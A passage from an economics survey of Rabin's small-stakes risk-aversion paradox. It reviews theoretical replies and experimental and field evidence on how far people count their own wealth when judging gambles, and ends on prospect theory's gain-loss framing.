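Under Cox and Sadiraj's function, a person choosing between a sure $1,000 and an even chance of $1,110 or $900 takes the gamble, because its average utility is about 503 and the sure amount's is 501. If the person first receives the $1,000 and is then offered an even chance to win $110 or lose $100, they refuse. The possible final amounts are the same in both cases, so the person's choices don't depend on final wealth alone.

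If the reference point can move, Rabin's premise also does not require a curved utility function. In Wakker's simplest example, each dollar gained counts as one and each dollar lost counts as slightly more than 1.1. The person refuses the $11 bet at every wealth level but accepts any 50-50 bet in which the gain is large enough compared with the loss. Rabin suggested loss aversion as the explanation, and Wakker agrees that it is the main one.

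Part of the disagreement is about words, since both sides accept that people often judge gambles by changes in wealth. But the term "expected utility" matters because economists often treat it as a standard of rational choice, which Wakker thinks is justified only when outcomes are amounts of final wealth. A person whose choice depends on whether $1,000 arrives before the gamble or as part of it does not meet that standard, and calling their preferences "expected utility" hides this.

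### Does the problem affect prospect theory?

Cox and Sadiraj argue that a different premise creates the same problem for prospect theory. Suppose that for every amount x above $100, a person prefers a sure gain of x to an even chance of x − 100 or x + 110. None of these outcomes is a loss, so loss aversion does not seem to help. The person must then prefer a sure $6,000 to an even chance of $4,000 or any other prize, however large, even under utility of income.

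Prospect theory also lets people give probabilities more or less weight than expected utility does. Estimates from published experiments put the weight on an even chance of the better outcome at about 0.42 instead of 0.5. Cox and Sadiraj therefore use a more generous gamble, an even chance of x − $75 or x + $110. Someone who refuses it for every x above $75 must again prefer a sure $6,000 to an even chance of $4,000 or a larger prize, however large that prize is.

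Wakker accepts the algebra but not the premise. With the parameters that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, prospect theory predicts that people stop refusing the more generous gamble, an even chance of x − $75 or x + $110 instead of a sure x, once x reaches about $175. Few people would insist on a sure $10,000 over an even chance of $9,925 or $10,110. Refusing the $11 bet at different levels of wealth is much easier to believe, because the person sees the same small gain and loss each time.

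The weight of 0.42 on the gain also explains the original refusal without any curvature or loss aversion. The $11 gain counts as 0.42 × 11 = 4.62 and the $10 loss as 0.58 × 10 = 5.80, so the person refuses. If the weights are the same at large stakes, the person accepts any 50-50 bet whose gain is more than about 1.4 times the loss.

### Other theories based on final wealth

Replacing expected utility with another theory does not remove the problem if the new theory still ranks final wealth and is smooth. Safra and Segal use Mark Machina's method. Around any gamble, a smooth theory ranks small changes almost as expected utility would, using a "local" utility curve specific to that gamble. Refusing the small bet at many wealth levels therefore shows the curvature of many of these local curves.

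To join these pieces into a conclusion about large bets, Safra and Segal need the local curves to change in a regular way. It is enough, for example, that absolute risk aversion on each curve never rises as the amount of money grows, or that it never falls as the whole gamble improves. The opposite of either condition also works. The refused large bets then differ slightly from those under expected utility. In some cases, the person refuses a one-in-four chance of a huge prize instead of an even chance. The result covers several well-known alternatives to expected utility, including some in which the probabilities do not enter linearly.

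Theories with kinks are an exception. Safra and Segal give an example from Faruk Gul's theory of disappointment aversion, in which people give extra weight to outcomes that fall short of what the gamble is worth to them. Whatever their wealth, the person refuses an even bet that risks $100 to win less than $200, but accepts any even bet whose gain is more than twice the loss. The kink is at the amount the gamble is worth, so it moves with wealth. Yaari's theory, with linear utility and weighted probabilities, is an exception for a similar reason.

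But kinks explain the refusal only if the person considers the gamble alone. Most people already face uncertainty about their income, investments or health, which economists call background risk. Mu and colleagues show that with enough background risk, accepting a favourable small gamble is better for anyone who prefers more money to less, because it gives at least as high a chance of ending with any given amount or more. This is called first-order stochastic dominance, and under both prospect theory and Gul's theory people choose the dominant option.

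The condition is linked to CARA utility. Suppose the chance that background wealth falls below a is proportional to e^(a/λ) when a is low, as in the Laplace distribution, which has thicker tails than the normal distribution. Adding an independent gamble multiplies that chance by the average of e^(−x/λ) over the gamble's outcomes x. This average is at most 1 exactly when a person with CARA coefficient 1/λ would accept the gamble. Mu and colleagues prove that the same condition is enough for the rest of the distribution.

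For the $11 bet, λ must be at least about $110, which means a standard deviation of at least about $156. For the logistic, another common distribution, the standard deviation must be at least $200. A normal distribution has thinner tails, so Mu and colleagues add a floor below which wealth cannot fall. With average wealth of $100,000 and a floor of zero, a standard deviation of $3,319 is enough.

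These amounts of background risk are modest. Mu and colleagues estimate that $100,000 in a fund tracking the S&P 500 share index has a standard deviation of about $1,000 over a day and $15,000 over a year. For the $550 bet that most of the wealthy bank clients refused, the required standard deviation is about $10,000 if the background risk follows a logistic distribution. If the clients' background risk was at least that large and had tails like the logistic distribution's, they could refuse the bet only by giving up a better distribution of final wealth or by judging the bet separately from the rest of their money.

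## Lottery choices observed at different levels of wealth

Rabin assumed that people refuse a small bet at every level of wealth, whereas log utility predicts that they accept it once they are wealthy enough. To test this, an experimenter has to offer one person the same bet at several levels of wealth. Making participants rich before each question is impractical, so the tests usually add a sum w to both options. The participant chooses between w for certain and, for example, an even chance of w + 110 or w − 100. For someone who cares only about final wealth, this is the same as being offered the bet while owning w. Participants also have wealth outside the experiment, so a person with log utility should start accepting at a lower w than the break-even formula indicates.

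### Sure sums of up to 110,000 euros

Cox, Sadiraj and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a plausible theory for decision under risk?*, ran three experiments of this kind, one in Magdeburg, Germany, and two in Calcutta, India. Each participant saw six values of w, on separate pages in random order, and for each one chose the sure sum, chose the bet, or reported indifference. Cox and colleagues counted the few indifferent answers as refusals. The last column of the table gives their estimate of the share of people whose underlying preference was to refuse the bet at all six values of w. The break-even wealth and the values of g follow from the formulas for log and CRRA utility.

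| Group | Even chance to | Sure sums w | Log break-even wealth | g needed to refuse at the largest w | Refuse throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magdeburg, 41 people | win 110 or lose 100 euros | 3,000 to 110,000 | 1,100 | about 100 | 54% |
| Calcutta, 30 people | win 30 or lose 20 rupees | 100 to 6,000 | 60 | about 99 | 43% |
| Calcutta, 40 people | win 90 or lose 50 rupees | 50 to 5,000 | 112.5 | about 43 | 82% |

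A person with log utility should have accepted all six bets in Magdeburg, because even the smallest sum was well above 1,100 euros. In Calcutta, a person with log utility and no other money should have refused only one bet, which offered an even chance of 140 rupees or nothing instead of a certain 50 rupees.

A moderately higher g does not explain the refusals. At g = 3, a person refuses the Magdeburg bet at 3,000 euros and accepts it at 9,000. Refusing it at 110,000 euros requires a g of about 100, which is high enough to imply the absurd refusals of larger bets that Rabin described. If the person also has 50,000 euros in savings outside the experiment, g would have to be about 145.

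The strongest evidence comes from the second Calcutta group, which was offered a generous bet and had the highest estimated share of refusers. Cox and colleagues calculate that, under expected utility, someone who refuses this bet at every sum up to 5,000 rupees must also prefer a sure 1,000 rupees to a 50-50 chance of 50 rupees or 32 billion rupees.

### How the experimenters paid

Each student was paid real rupees according to one of their six choices, picked by the roll of a die. *Is There a Plausible Theory for Decision under Risk?* (Cox, Sadiraj and colleagues, 2008), an earlier version of the study, reports that the students lived on stipends of 1,200 to 1,500 rupees a month. The largest sure sum was therefore worth four or five months' income, and the 50-rupee gap between the two outcomes of the smaller bet at least a day's.

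Paying all 41 Magdeburg participants up to 110,000 euros each was not feasible, so their payments depended on roulette. For each participant, the experimenter put 90 euros on number 19 at the Magdeburg casino, a bet that pays 35 to 1 and has a 1 in 38 chance of winning. If it won, the experimenter would put all the winnings on number 23. Two wins would yield 110,250 euros, enough to pay for any of the choices. Three randomly selected participants went along to the casino to check that the experimenter placed the bets.

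The chance of two wins is 1 in 1,444. Under expected utility these odds should not affect choices, because a small chance of payment shrinks the utility difference between two options without changing which is better. In practice they may matter a great deal. After accounting for the casino odds, the bet's average advantage of 5 euros was worth only about a third of a cent. Participants learned of the casino only after choosing, and none changed an answer when given the chance. Harrison, Lau and colleagues (2017), in *Small Stakes Risk Aversion in the Laboratory*, object that the wealth in this experiment was extremely risky and, from a participant's point of view, plausibly hypothetical.

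### What individual participants chose

In the raw answers from the 2008 version, refusals were less uniform than the estimates suggest. Of 42 people in Magdeburg, seven refused the bet at all six wealth levels and eleven never refused it. Another eight accepted it at 3,000 and 9,000 euros but refused it from 50,000 up. CRRA utility cannot produce the choices of these eight at any g, because it allows a switch only from refusing to accepting as wealth grows.

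In the first Calcutta group, nine of the 30 students never refused the gamble. Five refused it only in the first task on the list, where the sure sum was 100 rupees, as CRRA utility predicts for someone with no other money and a relative risk aversion g between about 1.7 and 16.5. Eight refused it over a range of sure sums spanning at least 3,900 rupees, but none of them refused it at every sum.

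The published percentages are higher because they come from a statistical model with only two types of people, those who prefer the sure sum all six times and those who prefer the bet all six times. Both types sometimes answer against their preference by mistake. The model, as Cox and colleagues fitted it in 2008, implied mistakes in 21% of answers in Magdeburg and 25% in Calcutta. A statistical test favoured a model that also included people who switch once. The estimates of 54% and 43% are therefore best read as the shares of people whose answers were closer to always refusing the bet than to always accepting it.

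But carelessness does not explain everything. Seven of the 42 people refused all six bets, whereas fewer than one would be expected to if they had answered at random, since the chance of doing so is about one in 64. Twenty of the 42 refused over a wealth range of at least 40,000 euros, which is wide enough for a version of Rabin's argument to apply. Expected utility implies that the eight people who refused at wealth levels from 50,000 euros up prefer a sure 56,000 euros to an even chance of 50,000 or about 1,100 trillion.

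The raw answers also fit poorly with the simplest form of loss aversion. If people treat the sure sum as their reference point, they see the same gain and the same loss on every page and should always give the same answer. But 24 of the 42 people in Magdeburg and 23 of the 30 in Calcutta varied their answers.

### American students with $15 to $135

Much of the evidence that people are cautious with small stakes comes from comparing different people. In *Resolving Rabin's paradox*, Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues (2019) defend using such comparisons to draw conclusions about a single person. They argue that if a participant refuses a bet, and most people who are 11 euros richer also refuse it, the participant would probably still refuse it with another 11 euros. Harrison and colleagues reject this inference because people with different wealth may also have different utility functions.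 They therefore varied the amount of money they offered each person.

The 590 participants were undergraduates at Georgia State University. Each made 28 choices between a sure sum and a gamble whose average payoff was $0.50 to $1.50 higher. The sure sum was between $15 and $30 in half the choices and between $120 and $135 in the other half. Several gambles appeared in both halves. For example, students could risk $8 to win $10 when the sure sum was $15 and again when it was $135. These choices were part of a set of 100, presented in random order, and the experimenters paid out one of them.

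The estimated probability of taking the sure sum was 68% at $15, 56% at $30, 38% at $120 and 33% at $135. The fitted curve crosses 50% at about $60, although no choice involved a sum between $30 and $120. Harrison and colleagues conclude that Rabin's premise is false for this population, but they expect the result to vary across populations.

Random answers would move the share of safe choices towards 50%, so noise cannot explain its fall to 33%. Log utility explains the fall if the students counted only the money on the screen as their wealth. Such a student would refuse all ten even-odds gambles at the low sums and accept seven of the ten at the high sums, according to the break-even formula. A student with log utility who also counted $350 in savings would have accepted all twenty.

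CRRA utility over total wealth explains these choices poorly, even with a high g. Suppose a student owns $5,000. The experiment offered an even chance to win $11 or lose $10 at sums of $20 and $130. To refuse this gamble at a total of $5,020 and accept it at $5,130, the student would need a g between about 45.6 and 46.6. A few students might have a g in that narrow range, but not enough of them to halve the share of safe choices. The experiment therefore undermines Rabin's premise, but it doesn't support the idea that students add what they own to the stakes.

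The two sets of results remain hard to reconcile. The American students mostly chose the gamble once the sure sum was around ten times the possible loss, whereas many of the Calcutta students still refused it when the sure sum was at least 50 times the possible loss. The participants, currencies and statistical methods all differed, and no single experiment has varied these one at a time.

### Choices in a mobile game

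In laboratory tests, the experimenter does not know what else participants own. Huber and colleagues avoided this problem in *On the change of risk aversion in wealth* by studying *Crashy Cakes*, a mobile game with its own currency. Players earn the currency by playing and spend it on new characters and temporary upgrades. They cannot buy it with real money or exchange it for anything outside the game, so a player's balance is a complete measure of wealth within the game.

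After each sufficiently good round, the player chose between a sure amount and a gamble with two equally likely prizes. The game assigned each player at random to one of two groups:

- In the fixed-stakes group, the gamble paid 150 or 10 units, and the sure amount was between 60 and 90.
- In the proportional group, the gamble paid 15% or 1% of the player's balance, and the sure amount was between 6% and 9% of it.

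The two versions are identical for a player with 1,000 units. The screen showed the player's current balance and the balance each outcome would produce. The final sample contains 19,400 choices by 2,216 players, collected over 60 days in the summer of 2020.

Comparing balances and choices directly could mislead, because a player's balance depends partly on earlier gambles, and a player who likes risk may be richer for that reason. Huber and colleagues therefore used the balance at the previous lottery as an instrument. They predicted each player's current balance from it, then related choices to the predicted balance. For a player's first lottery, they set the previous balance to zero. They also compared each player only with the same player at other times, so that lasting differences between cautious and bold players could not affect the result. The method reduces the problem but doesn't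 remove it, because the previous balance also depends partly on earlier gambles.

In both groups, players took the sure amount less often when they were richer. When a player's balance was one standard deviation higher (a little over 900 units), they took it 3.9 percentage points less often in the fixed-stakes group and 3.4 points less often in the proportional group.

The first result agrees with log and CRRA utility. A player with log utility who counts only game currency as wealth would take the sure amount in 13 of the 16 possible fixed-stakes lotteries at a balance of 100 units, 8 at 350, 7 at 850 and 6 at 1,800. A fall of 3.9 points per 900 units is similar in size.

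The second result conflicts with CRRA utility, under which wealth does not affect choices when all the stakes are proportional to it. A player with log utility, for example, takes the sure amount in 7 of the 16 proportional lotteries at every balance. Huber and colleagues conclude that relative risk aversion falls with wealth, and suggest the more flexible expo-power utility function, which allows this. The departure from CRRA is small, though. If players applied a precise cut-off, a fall of 3.4 points would correspond to a fall in g of only about 0.5.

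The size of the second effect also depends on a few very rich players. Huber and colleagues excluded choices made with a balance above 6,000 units, which removed 216 of the 9,446 choices in the proportional group. This restriction was not in their analysis plan. With those choices included, the estimated fall per 1,000 units shrinks from 3.7 points to 0.5 but remains statistically significant. The evidence is therefore stronger for a fall in relative risk aversion among players with ordinary balances than for a steady decline at all levels.

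Huber and colleagues also checked whether players grew bored with the safe option over time, since balances tend to rise as people play. Controlling for a steady time trend made the effects smaller, but the main estimates stayed significant.

### Can game currency stand in for money?

Players did appear to value the currency. They kept buying things throughout their time in the game, with no visible fall in purchases as they gained experience. In the proportional group, they were 4.7 points less likely to take the sure amount when only the gamble's higher prize would let them afford the next item in the shop. This shows that the currency's value depended on particular prices. A player who needs 100 more units for a new character has a sensible reason to gamble that a smooth utility curve doesn't capture.

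Some choices involved almost no deliberation. Every choice made in under 2.5 seconds was for the sure amount, compared with 28.7% of choices that took longer than 3.5 seconds. Huber and colleagues accounted for these quick answers in their estimates.

The most important difference between game currency and money appears when a player has almost none left. Log utility makes people very cautious when a loss would leave them with almost nothing, but a player with no currency can still play the next round and earn more. People also play games for excitement and may take more risks there than with their savings, so Huber and colleagues interpret only the change in risk aversion, not its level. Most of the players were men aged 16 to 25, and it is uncertain whether older people with rent to pay would change their choices in the same way.

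### Does wealth make people bolder?

Earlier studies mostly compared people who already differed in wealth. In the late 1970s, the economist Hans Binswanger offered farmers in rural India a choice of gambles with real payoffs, the largest worth more than a month's wages for an unskilled labourer. Wealthier farmers were slightly less cautious, but the difference was not statistically significant.

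Luigi Guiso and Monica Paiella (2008) used a survey in which Italian households stated the most they would pay for a hypothetical risky security. Absolute risk aversion was lower in better-off households, which counts against CARA utility. But it fell by only about 0.7% for each 1% rise in household resources, while CRRA utility requires a 1% fall. This implies relative risk aversion rises with wealth, the opposite of the result from the mobile game.

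Comparisons between households cannot show whether wealth changes a person's attitude to risk, because that attitude can also change their wealth. Suppose two people each start with $10,000 and leave it to grow for 30 years. The cautious one earns 2% a year and ends with about $18,000, while the bold one invests in shares, earns 6% a year and ends with about $57,000. A survey would find that the richer person takes more risk, even if neither person's attitude has changed. Family background and education may also affect both wealth and caution. Some studies of household portfolios follow the same people over time, which helps, but a person's wealth often changes for reasons that also affect their view of risk, such as a recession.

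Laboratory experiments can change wealth directly. In Haim Levy's 1994 experiment, participants' holdings rose and fell over successive rounds of investment, and the results supported the hypothesis that absolute risk aversion falls as wealth rises. But the amounts were small compared with most people's total wealth, and gains in earlier rounds depended partly on the risks participants had chosen to take.

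Random assignment solves this second problem. Bejarano, Cevallos and Palma (2025), in *The Relationship Between Shocks and Higher-Order Risk Attitudes*, registered a trial in which American adults receive $20, $60 or $100 at random and decide how much of it to invest in a risky asset. The asset has a 50% chance of returning 2.5 times the amount invested (five times in some rounds) and a 50% chance of losing it all. Each participant has a 10% chance of being paid. The trial was still running when the researchers last updated its registration in December 2025.

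A person with log utility who counts only the experimental money would invest a sixth of it when the multiple is 2.5, which is $3.33 out of $20 or $16.67 out of $100. If they instead counted total wealth above $600, they would invest everything in all three cases. Under either assumption, the share invested does not depend on the amount received. If the share falls as the amount rises, people may be counting a little of their own money, perhaps a few hundred dollars or less.

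The trial also separates the amount of money from the experience of gaining or losing it. Some participants receive $60 for certain. Others receive $60 as the better result of a 50/50 gamble between $20 and $60, or as the worse result of a 50/50 gamble between $60 and $100. If only final wealth matters, all three groups should invest the same amount on average.

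## Whether people add their own wealth to the stakes

A person's wealth can change their choice between gambles only if they add it to the outcomes before judging them, instead of looking only at the prizes. Economists call this asset integration.

There are many possibilities between adding everything and adding nothing. A simple way to write them is

u(a·w + x),

where x is the prize, w is initial wealth and a is a weight. With a = 1 the person integrates fully, and with a = 0 they judge the prize alone. Under log utility, the break-even wealth for an even chance to win G or lose L becomes GL/(a(G − L)). A person who counts a tenth of their wealth accepts the $110 bet above $11,000 instead of $1,100, and a person who counts one dollar in every ten thousand accepts it only above $11 million.

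### What Paraguayan farmers bet

Schechter (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, made an early attempt to combine bets with data on the same people's finances, and compared the two extremes. In 2002, 188 people from farming households in rural Paraguay received 8,000 guaranies, two thirds of a day's wages, and chose how much of it to stake on the roll of a die. A one lost the stake, a two returned half of it, and each higher number returned another half, up to two and a half times the stake for a six. The average profit was 25% of the stake. Schechter calculated how cautious each person had to be to stake no more than they did, which depends on what they counted as their wealth.

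| What the farmer counts besides the winnings | Average lower bound on g |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.81 |
| That day's income | 1.92 |
| Present and future income, with the option to save | 2,428 |
| Land, animals and tools | 2,062 |

The jump comes from saving. At the 17.5% annual interest rate that Schechter assumed, a farmer who can save winnings should bet like a farmer 2,382 times richer who has to spend them the same day. Under log utility, anyone who counts at least 22,800 guaranies of wealth (less than two days' wages), including the 8,000, should bet all 8,000.

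Risky income explains only a little of the farmers' caution. Even if each farmer had an equal chance of earning 75% more or 75% less for the rest of their life, the figure of 2,428 would fall only to 608. One farmer gave a simpler explanation, saying he planned to get drunk on his "special winnings" because they were not part of his salary and his wife had no claim on them.

Each farmer made one choice, which is enough to work out g once the weight is fixed but not to estimate both.

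### The same people at small and large stakes

Choices at two very different scales can separate the weight people give their own wealth from their risk aversion, g. A person with CRRA utility who counts only the prizes makes the same choices when every prize is multiplied by 20. A person who also counts some of their own money becomes more cautious as the stakes grow, because that money cushions a small gamble much better than a large one. The size of the change shows how much of their own money they count.

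In *Measuring Risk Aversion and the Wealth Effect* (2005, final version 2008), Heinemann applied this idea to a well-known experiment by Charles Holt and Susan Laury. Participants made ten choices between a safer option, paying $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, paying $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize was the same for both options and rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. After giving up their winnings, participants later faced the same ten choices with all prizes multiplied by 20, 50 or 90.

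The median participant took the safer option until the chance of the higher payoff exceeded 50% at the original stakes, and 60% when the stakes were 20 times as large. Heinemann finds that CRRA utility can produce this pattern only if the participant adds no more than $7.50 of their own money to the stakes.

Suppose instead that the participant has $1,000 and counts all of it. Taking the safer option at 50% and small stakes then requires g above about 100. Taking the riskier option at 70% and large stakes requires g below about 27, so no single value of g fits both choices.

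Of the 160 participants whose choices Heinemann could use, 90% made choices that fit CRRA utility if they were assumed to add some amount of their own wealth to the stakes, and 55% made choices that fit only if that amount was under $50. Heinemann also fitted one curve to all the participants, using a more flexible formula that lets relative risk aversion rise with the stakes, and estimated that they added 19 cents of their own wealth.

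The weight people gave their own wealth is unknown here, because Holt and Laury did not record what participants owned. Another explanation that fits the data is that people count all their wealth, and their relative risk aversion falls as final wealth rises. But for a student with $1,000, relative risk aversion would have to be extremely high over the first few dollars of a prize and much lower over the next $70 or so. Rabin's argument makes that hard to accept, because it applies whether relative risk aversion rises or falls.

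### The recorded wealth of 442 Danes

Danish tax records make it possible to estimate directly how much weight people give their own wealth. Andersen, Cox and colleagues (2018), in *Asset Integration and Attitudes Toward Risk*, matched these records to the choices of 442 adults from Greater Copenhagen. In early 2015, each participant chose one lottery from each of 60 pairs, with prizes of up to 6,750 kroner (about $1,000) and a one-in-ten chance of playing out one choice for money. Their net wealth, which counted homes, shares, bonds, bank accounts, pensions and cars, minus debts, averaged about 3.07 million kroner ($463,000).

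Andersen and colleagues allowed for the possibility that a krone of wealth and a krone of prize money are imperfect substitutes. A hundred dollars of equity in a house, for example, is harder to spend than a hundred dollars in cash. They therefore replaced the sum a·w + x with

(a·w^ρ + x^ρ)^(1/ρ).

When ρ = 1, this is the plain sum. The further ρ falls below 1, the less easily wealth and prizes substitute for each other. If a is zero, neither wealth nor ρ affects any choice.

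They then estimated the values of a, ρ and g, and the amount of random error, that made the observed choices most likely. The estimated weight on wealth was 0.000006, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Multiplied by average wealth, it gives 19 kroner, or less than $3. A model that ignored wealth fitted almost as well, while a model that counted all of it fitted far worse. When the model let people weight probabilities unevenly, as in prospect theory, the estimated weight on wealth was still only about 0.00001.

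The estimate relies on differences in prizes and differences in wealth between people. If everyone counted all their wealth but richer Danes were naturally more cautious, the estimated weight on wealth would be too low. Andersen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out without observing the same person at different levels of wealth.

Separate estimates for each person reduce the worry, because each relies only on how that person's choices change with the prizes. Andersen, Cox and colleagues (2016) report in *Asset Integration and Attitudes to Risk*, an earlier version of the study, that 77% of participants behaved as if they counted less than 10 kroner of their own wealth. About 8% seemed to count between 1,000 and 100,000 kroner and 3% more than that, but nobody counted all of their wealth.

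However, CRRA utility applied to the prizes alone does not fit all of the Danes' choices. Of the 442, 220 also answered questions like those in Magdeburg and Calcutta, such as whether to swap a sure sum for an even chance of 180 kroner more or 160 less. With the estimated g of 0.64, someone who counts only the prizes would keep a sure 300 kroner but gamble when the sure sum is 2,700. The participants showed no significant fall in caution as the sure sum grew.

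The fitted model also makes strange predictions when a gamble may pay nothing. It predicts that a Dane with average wealth would accept about 116 kroner in place of a one-in-five chance of 5,000 kroner, which is worth 1,000 on average. This happens because the model adds so little of the person's wealth to the prizes that winning nothing is almost equivalent to having nothing.

### Three Dutch experiments

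Researchers outside Denmark cannot easily get the Danish records, so Gu, Walker and Yoo (2025), in *Narrow Framing in Risk Aversion Experiments*, tested the finding on a Dutch survey panel. Narrow framing is their term for judging a gamble apart from the rest of one's money. Panel members report their assets, debts and income, and some had taken part in at least one of three earlier experiments on risk, though only 79 had taken part in all three.

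The baseline model applied CRRA utility to the sum a·w + x. Gu and colleagues estimated it once using wealth as w and once using monthly income.

| Experiment | People | Prizes | Mean personal wealth | Weight on personal wealth | Weight on personal monthly income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 2,835 to 3,300 | €5 to €65, or 150 times as much | €44,150 | Below 0.0001 | 0.007 |
| 2012 | 388 to 415 | €0.40 to €340 | €38,040 | Below 0.00001 | Below 0.00001 |
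| 2013 | 1,916 to 2,030 | €0 to €300, hypothetical | €44,370 | Below 0.00001 | Below 0.0005 |

The weights on household wealth were similarly small, all below 0.001. The weight on wealth was significantly different from zero only in the 2009 experiment, and only in a one-sided test at the 5% level. The weights on income were also small, but nearly all were significant in the same test, with the weight on household income in 2013 narrowly missing that threshold. In the 2009 experiment, the average personal income of €1,430 a month counted as about €10, and the average household income of €2,820 as about €8.50.

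People who managed their household's finances added no more of their wealth to the stakes than people who did not. The weight on wealth also stayed small when Gu and colleagues split the 2009 participants into ten groups by wealth or income and estimated it separately for each group.

### How a small weight changes the predicted flips

Suppose a person with log utility can have €30 for certain or an even chance of €65 or €5, which is worth €35 on average. If the person counts c euros of their own wealth, the two options are equally good when (c + 30)² = (c + 65)(c + 5), which gives c = 57.50. With full integration, the person counts all their wealth, and nearly every adult has more than €57.50 and should gamble. With a weight of 0.0001, the upper limit for the 2009 experiment, the person needs at least €575,000 in wealth to accept the gamble.

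At a weight of 0.0001, mean wealth of €44,150 counts as €4.42. Doubling it raises the counted amount to €8.83, still far below €57.50, so the person takes the sure €30 in both cases. Doubling would change the choice only if the sure amount were between about €21.15 and €23.12. The true weight is smaller, so the actual range is even narrower.

Because an average can hide a minority who do count their wealth, Gu and colleagues fitted a model with three types of people to the 2009 data. About 76% counted none of their wealth, about 24% counted 0.2% of it, and practically nobody counted 30%. For someone who counts 0.2%, the break-even wealth in the €30 example is €28,750, well within the ordinary range. A simpler model of the 2013 experiment allowed people to count either none or 30% of their wealth, and put about 9% of them at 30%.

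### Whether large stakes are different

Most of these prizes were worth a few days' pay at most. A person who ignores their savings when €65 is at stake might still consider them when choosing between a fixed and a variable mortgage.

People may think more about their own money when the stakes are large. In the 2009 experiment, the group facing hypothetical prizes of €750 to €9,750 had an estimated weight on personal income of 0.295, so an income of €1,430 counted as about €420. The group with ordinary hypothetical prizes had a weight of 0.004, or about €6. But the estimate for large stakes was imprecise, and the same group's weights on household income and on both measures of wealth were 0.002 or less. The higher weight on personal income may also be making up for a utility curve of the wrong shape, since one would expect a jump like this if the counted amount simply grew with the prizes.

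Bombardini and Trebbi (2010), in *Risk Aversion and Expected Utility Theory*, studied the Italian game show *Affari Tuoi*, in which contestants hold a sealed box worth up to €500,000 and receive cash offers to give it up. Log utility described the average contestant well, and contestants were almost neutral towards risk when the prizes were small. They reached similar conclusions whether they defined utility over wealth or over income.

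In one episode, a housekeeper with two possible prizes left, €1 and €100,000, refused an offer of €33,000. Because the show pays out at least €50, a contestant with log utility who counted only the prizes would have accepted anything above about €2,236. One who also counted more than about €31,800 of their own money would have refused the €33,000. Her refusal could mean that people count their own wealth when the stakes are large, but a lower g also raises the offer a contestant will hold out for. With g = ½, a contestant who counted none of their own money would have turned down offers of up to about €26,100. A single refusal therefore cannot show whether a contestant has a low g or gives their own wealth a high weight.

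Evidence from people's investments is mixed. Heinemann notes that many employees hold shares in the company that pays their wages, which makes little sense if they consider all their risks together. Yet many investors also spread their money across assets, which suggests that they consider their total wealth. Heinemann proposes offering people the same payoffs as lotteries and as financial assets, to see whether describing them as assets makes people think of their wealth.

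### Errors in wealth and in the model

The Dutch figures rely on self-reported wealth. Random mistakes in these reports tend to push the estimated weight on wealth towards zero, because they weaken any measured link between wealth and choices. The survey also credited a couple's joint assets to whichever partner managed the finances. Gu and colleagues reply that people act on what they believe they own, so a mistaken belief may predict choices just as well as the true figure.

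The Danish records avoid most reporting errors, and the result was the same. The records leave out cash, valuables, shares in private companies and future earnings, but including these would not make full integration fit better. Under full integration, a person with more wealth should be even closer to neutral towards small risks, and the Danes were not close to neutral. In both countries the researchers set negative wealth to zero, which affected about 5% of the Danes and 7% of the Dutch.

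The estimates are more sensitive to the formula that combines wealth and prizes. When Gu and colleagues allowed wealth and prizes to be imperfect substitutes, the weight on personal wealth in the 2012 experiment rose from almost nothing to 0.11. With the estimated ρ of 0.27, having the average wealth of €38,040 and no prize gives the same utility as having no wealth and a prize of about €11, so the weight does not mean that people counted 11% of their wealth. The estimated weight was also too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

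With household income from the same experiment, the formula gave a weight of 1.75 and implied that the person loves risk, which Gu and colleagues regard as implausible. They had similar trouble with a public version of the Danish data, in which simulated wealth replaces the confidential records. The original program stopped at a ρ of almost zero, while their own found a slightly better fit at 0.735. Both programs estimated the weight at about 0.0001 or less.

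## The same final amounts described as gains or as losses

People who judge prizes separately from their savings may also ignore money they received a moment ago. If so, their choice can change when the same final amounts are described differently, which no utility function over final wealth allows.

### Two routes to 1,500 pounds

Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, tested whether describing the same final amounts as gains or as losses changes people's choices. They asked two hypothetical questions in Israeli pounds, when the median family's net income was about 3,000 a month. One group of 70 people imagined receiving 1,000 pounds on top of what they owned, then chose between a certain gain of 500 and an even chance of gaining 1,000 or nothing. Another 68 people imagined receiving 2,000 pounds, then chose between a certain loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000 or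 nothing.

| Question | Bonus | Certain option leaves | Gamble leaves | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains | 1,000 | w + 1,500 | w + 1,000 or w + 2,000 | 16% |
| Losses | 2,000 | w + 1,500 | w + 1,000 or w + 2,000 | 69% |

A person with log utility takes the certain amount in both questions at every level of initial wealth, because the gamble has the same average but more risk. A person who enjoys risk takes the gamble in both. If Kahneman and Tversky had offered the same options after each bonus, the final amounts would have differed by 1,000 pounds between the questions, and a change in preference could have been an ordinary effect of wealth.

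Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves directly. But a gap of 53 percentage points is far too large to be due to chance in groups of this size.

### The value of a change

Kahneman and Tversky's explanation is that people drop whatever the options have in common, here the bonus, and judge the rest as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now. Each extra pound gained matters less than the one before, and so does each extra pound lost. Loss aversion adds extra weight to losses. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) kept this shape in a later version of the theory. A simple formula for it, with x as the size of the change, is:

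- value of a gain: x^a
- value of a loss: −λ·x^a

Here a is between 0 and 1, and λ is the loss weight. Suppose a = 0.9 and λ = 2, with no uneven weighting of probabilities. A certain gain of 500 has a value of 269, while an even chance of gaining 1,000 has a value of 251, so the person takes the certain gain. A certain loss of 500 has a value of −537, while an even chance of losing 1,000 has a value of −501, so the person gambles. The curvature, set by a, causes the switch from the certain option to the gamble. The loss weight doesn't affect the choice between losses because it multiplies the values of both options.

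Loss aversion matters when a gamble mixes gains with losses. In an even chance to win $11 or lose $10, the gain has a value of 8.7 and the loss a value of −15.9, so the person refuses. The calculation does not include initial wealth, so at any wealth the person needs a possible gain of about $22 to risk $10 and about $216 to risk $100. As in Wakker's simpler example, the absurd refusals in Rabin's theorem therefore do not follow.

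Kahneman and Tversky inferred from people's dislike of fair bets that losses weigh more than equal gains. If people prefer not betting to an even chance of winning or losing x, then losing x must reduce value by more than gaining x increases it.

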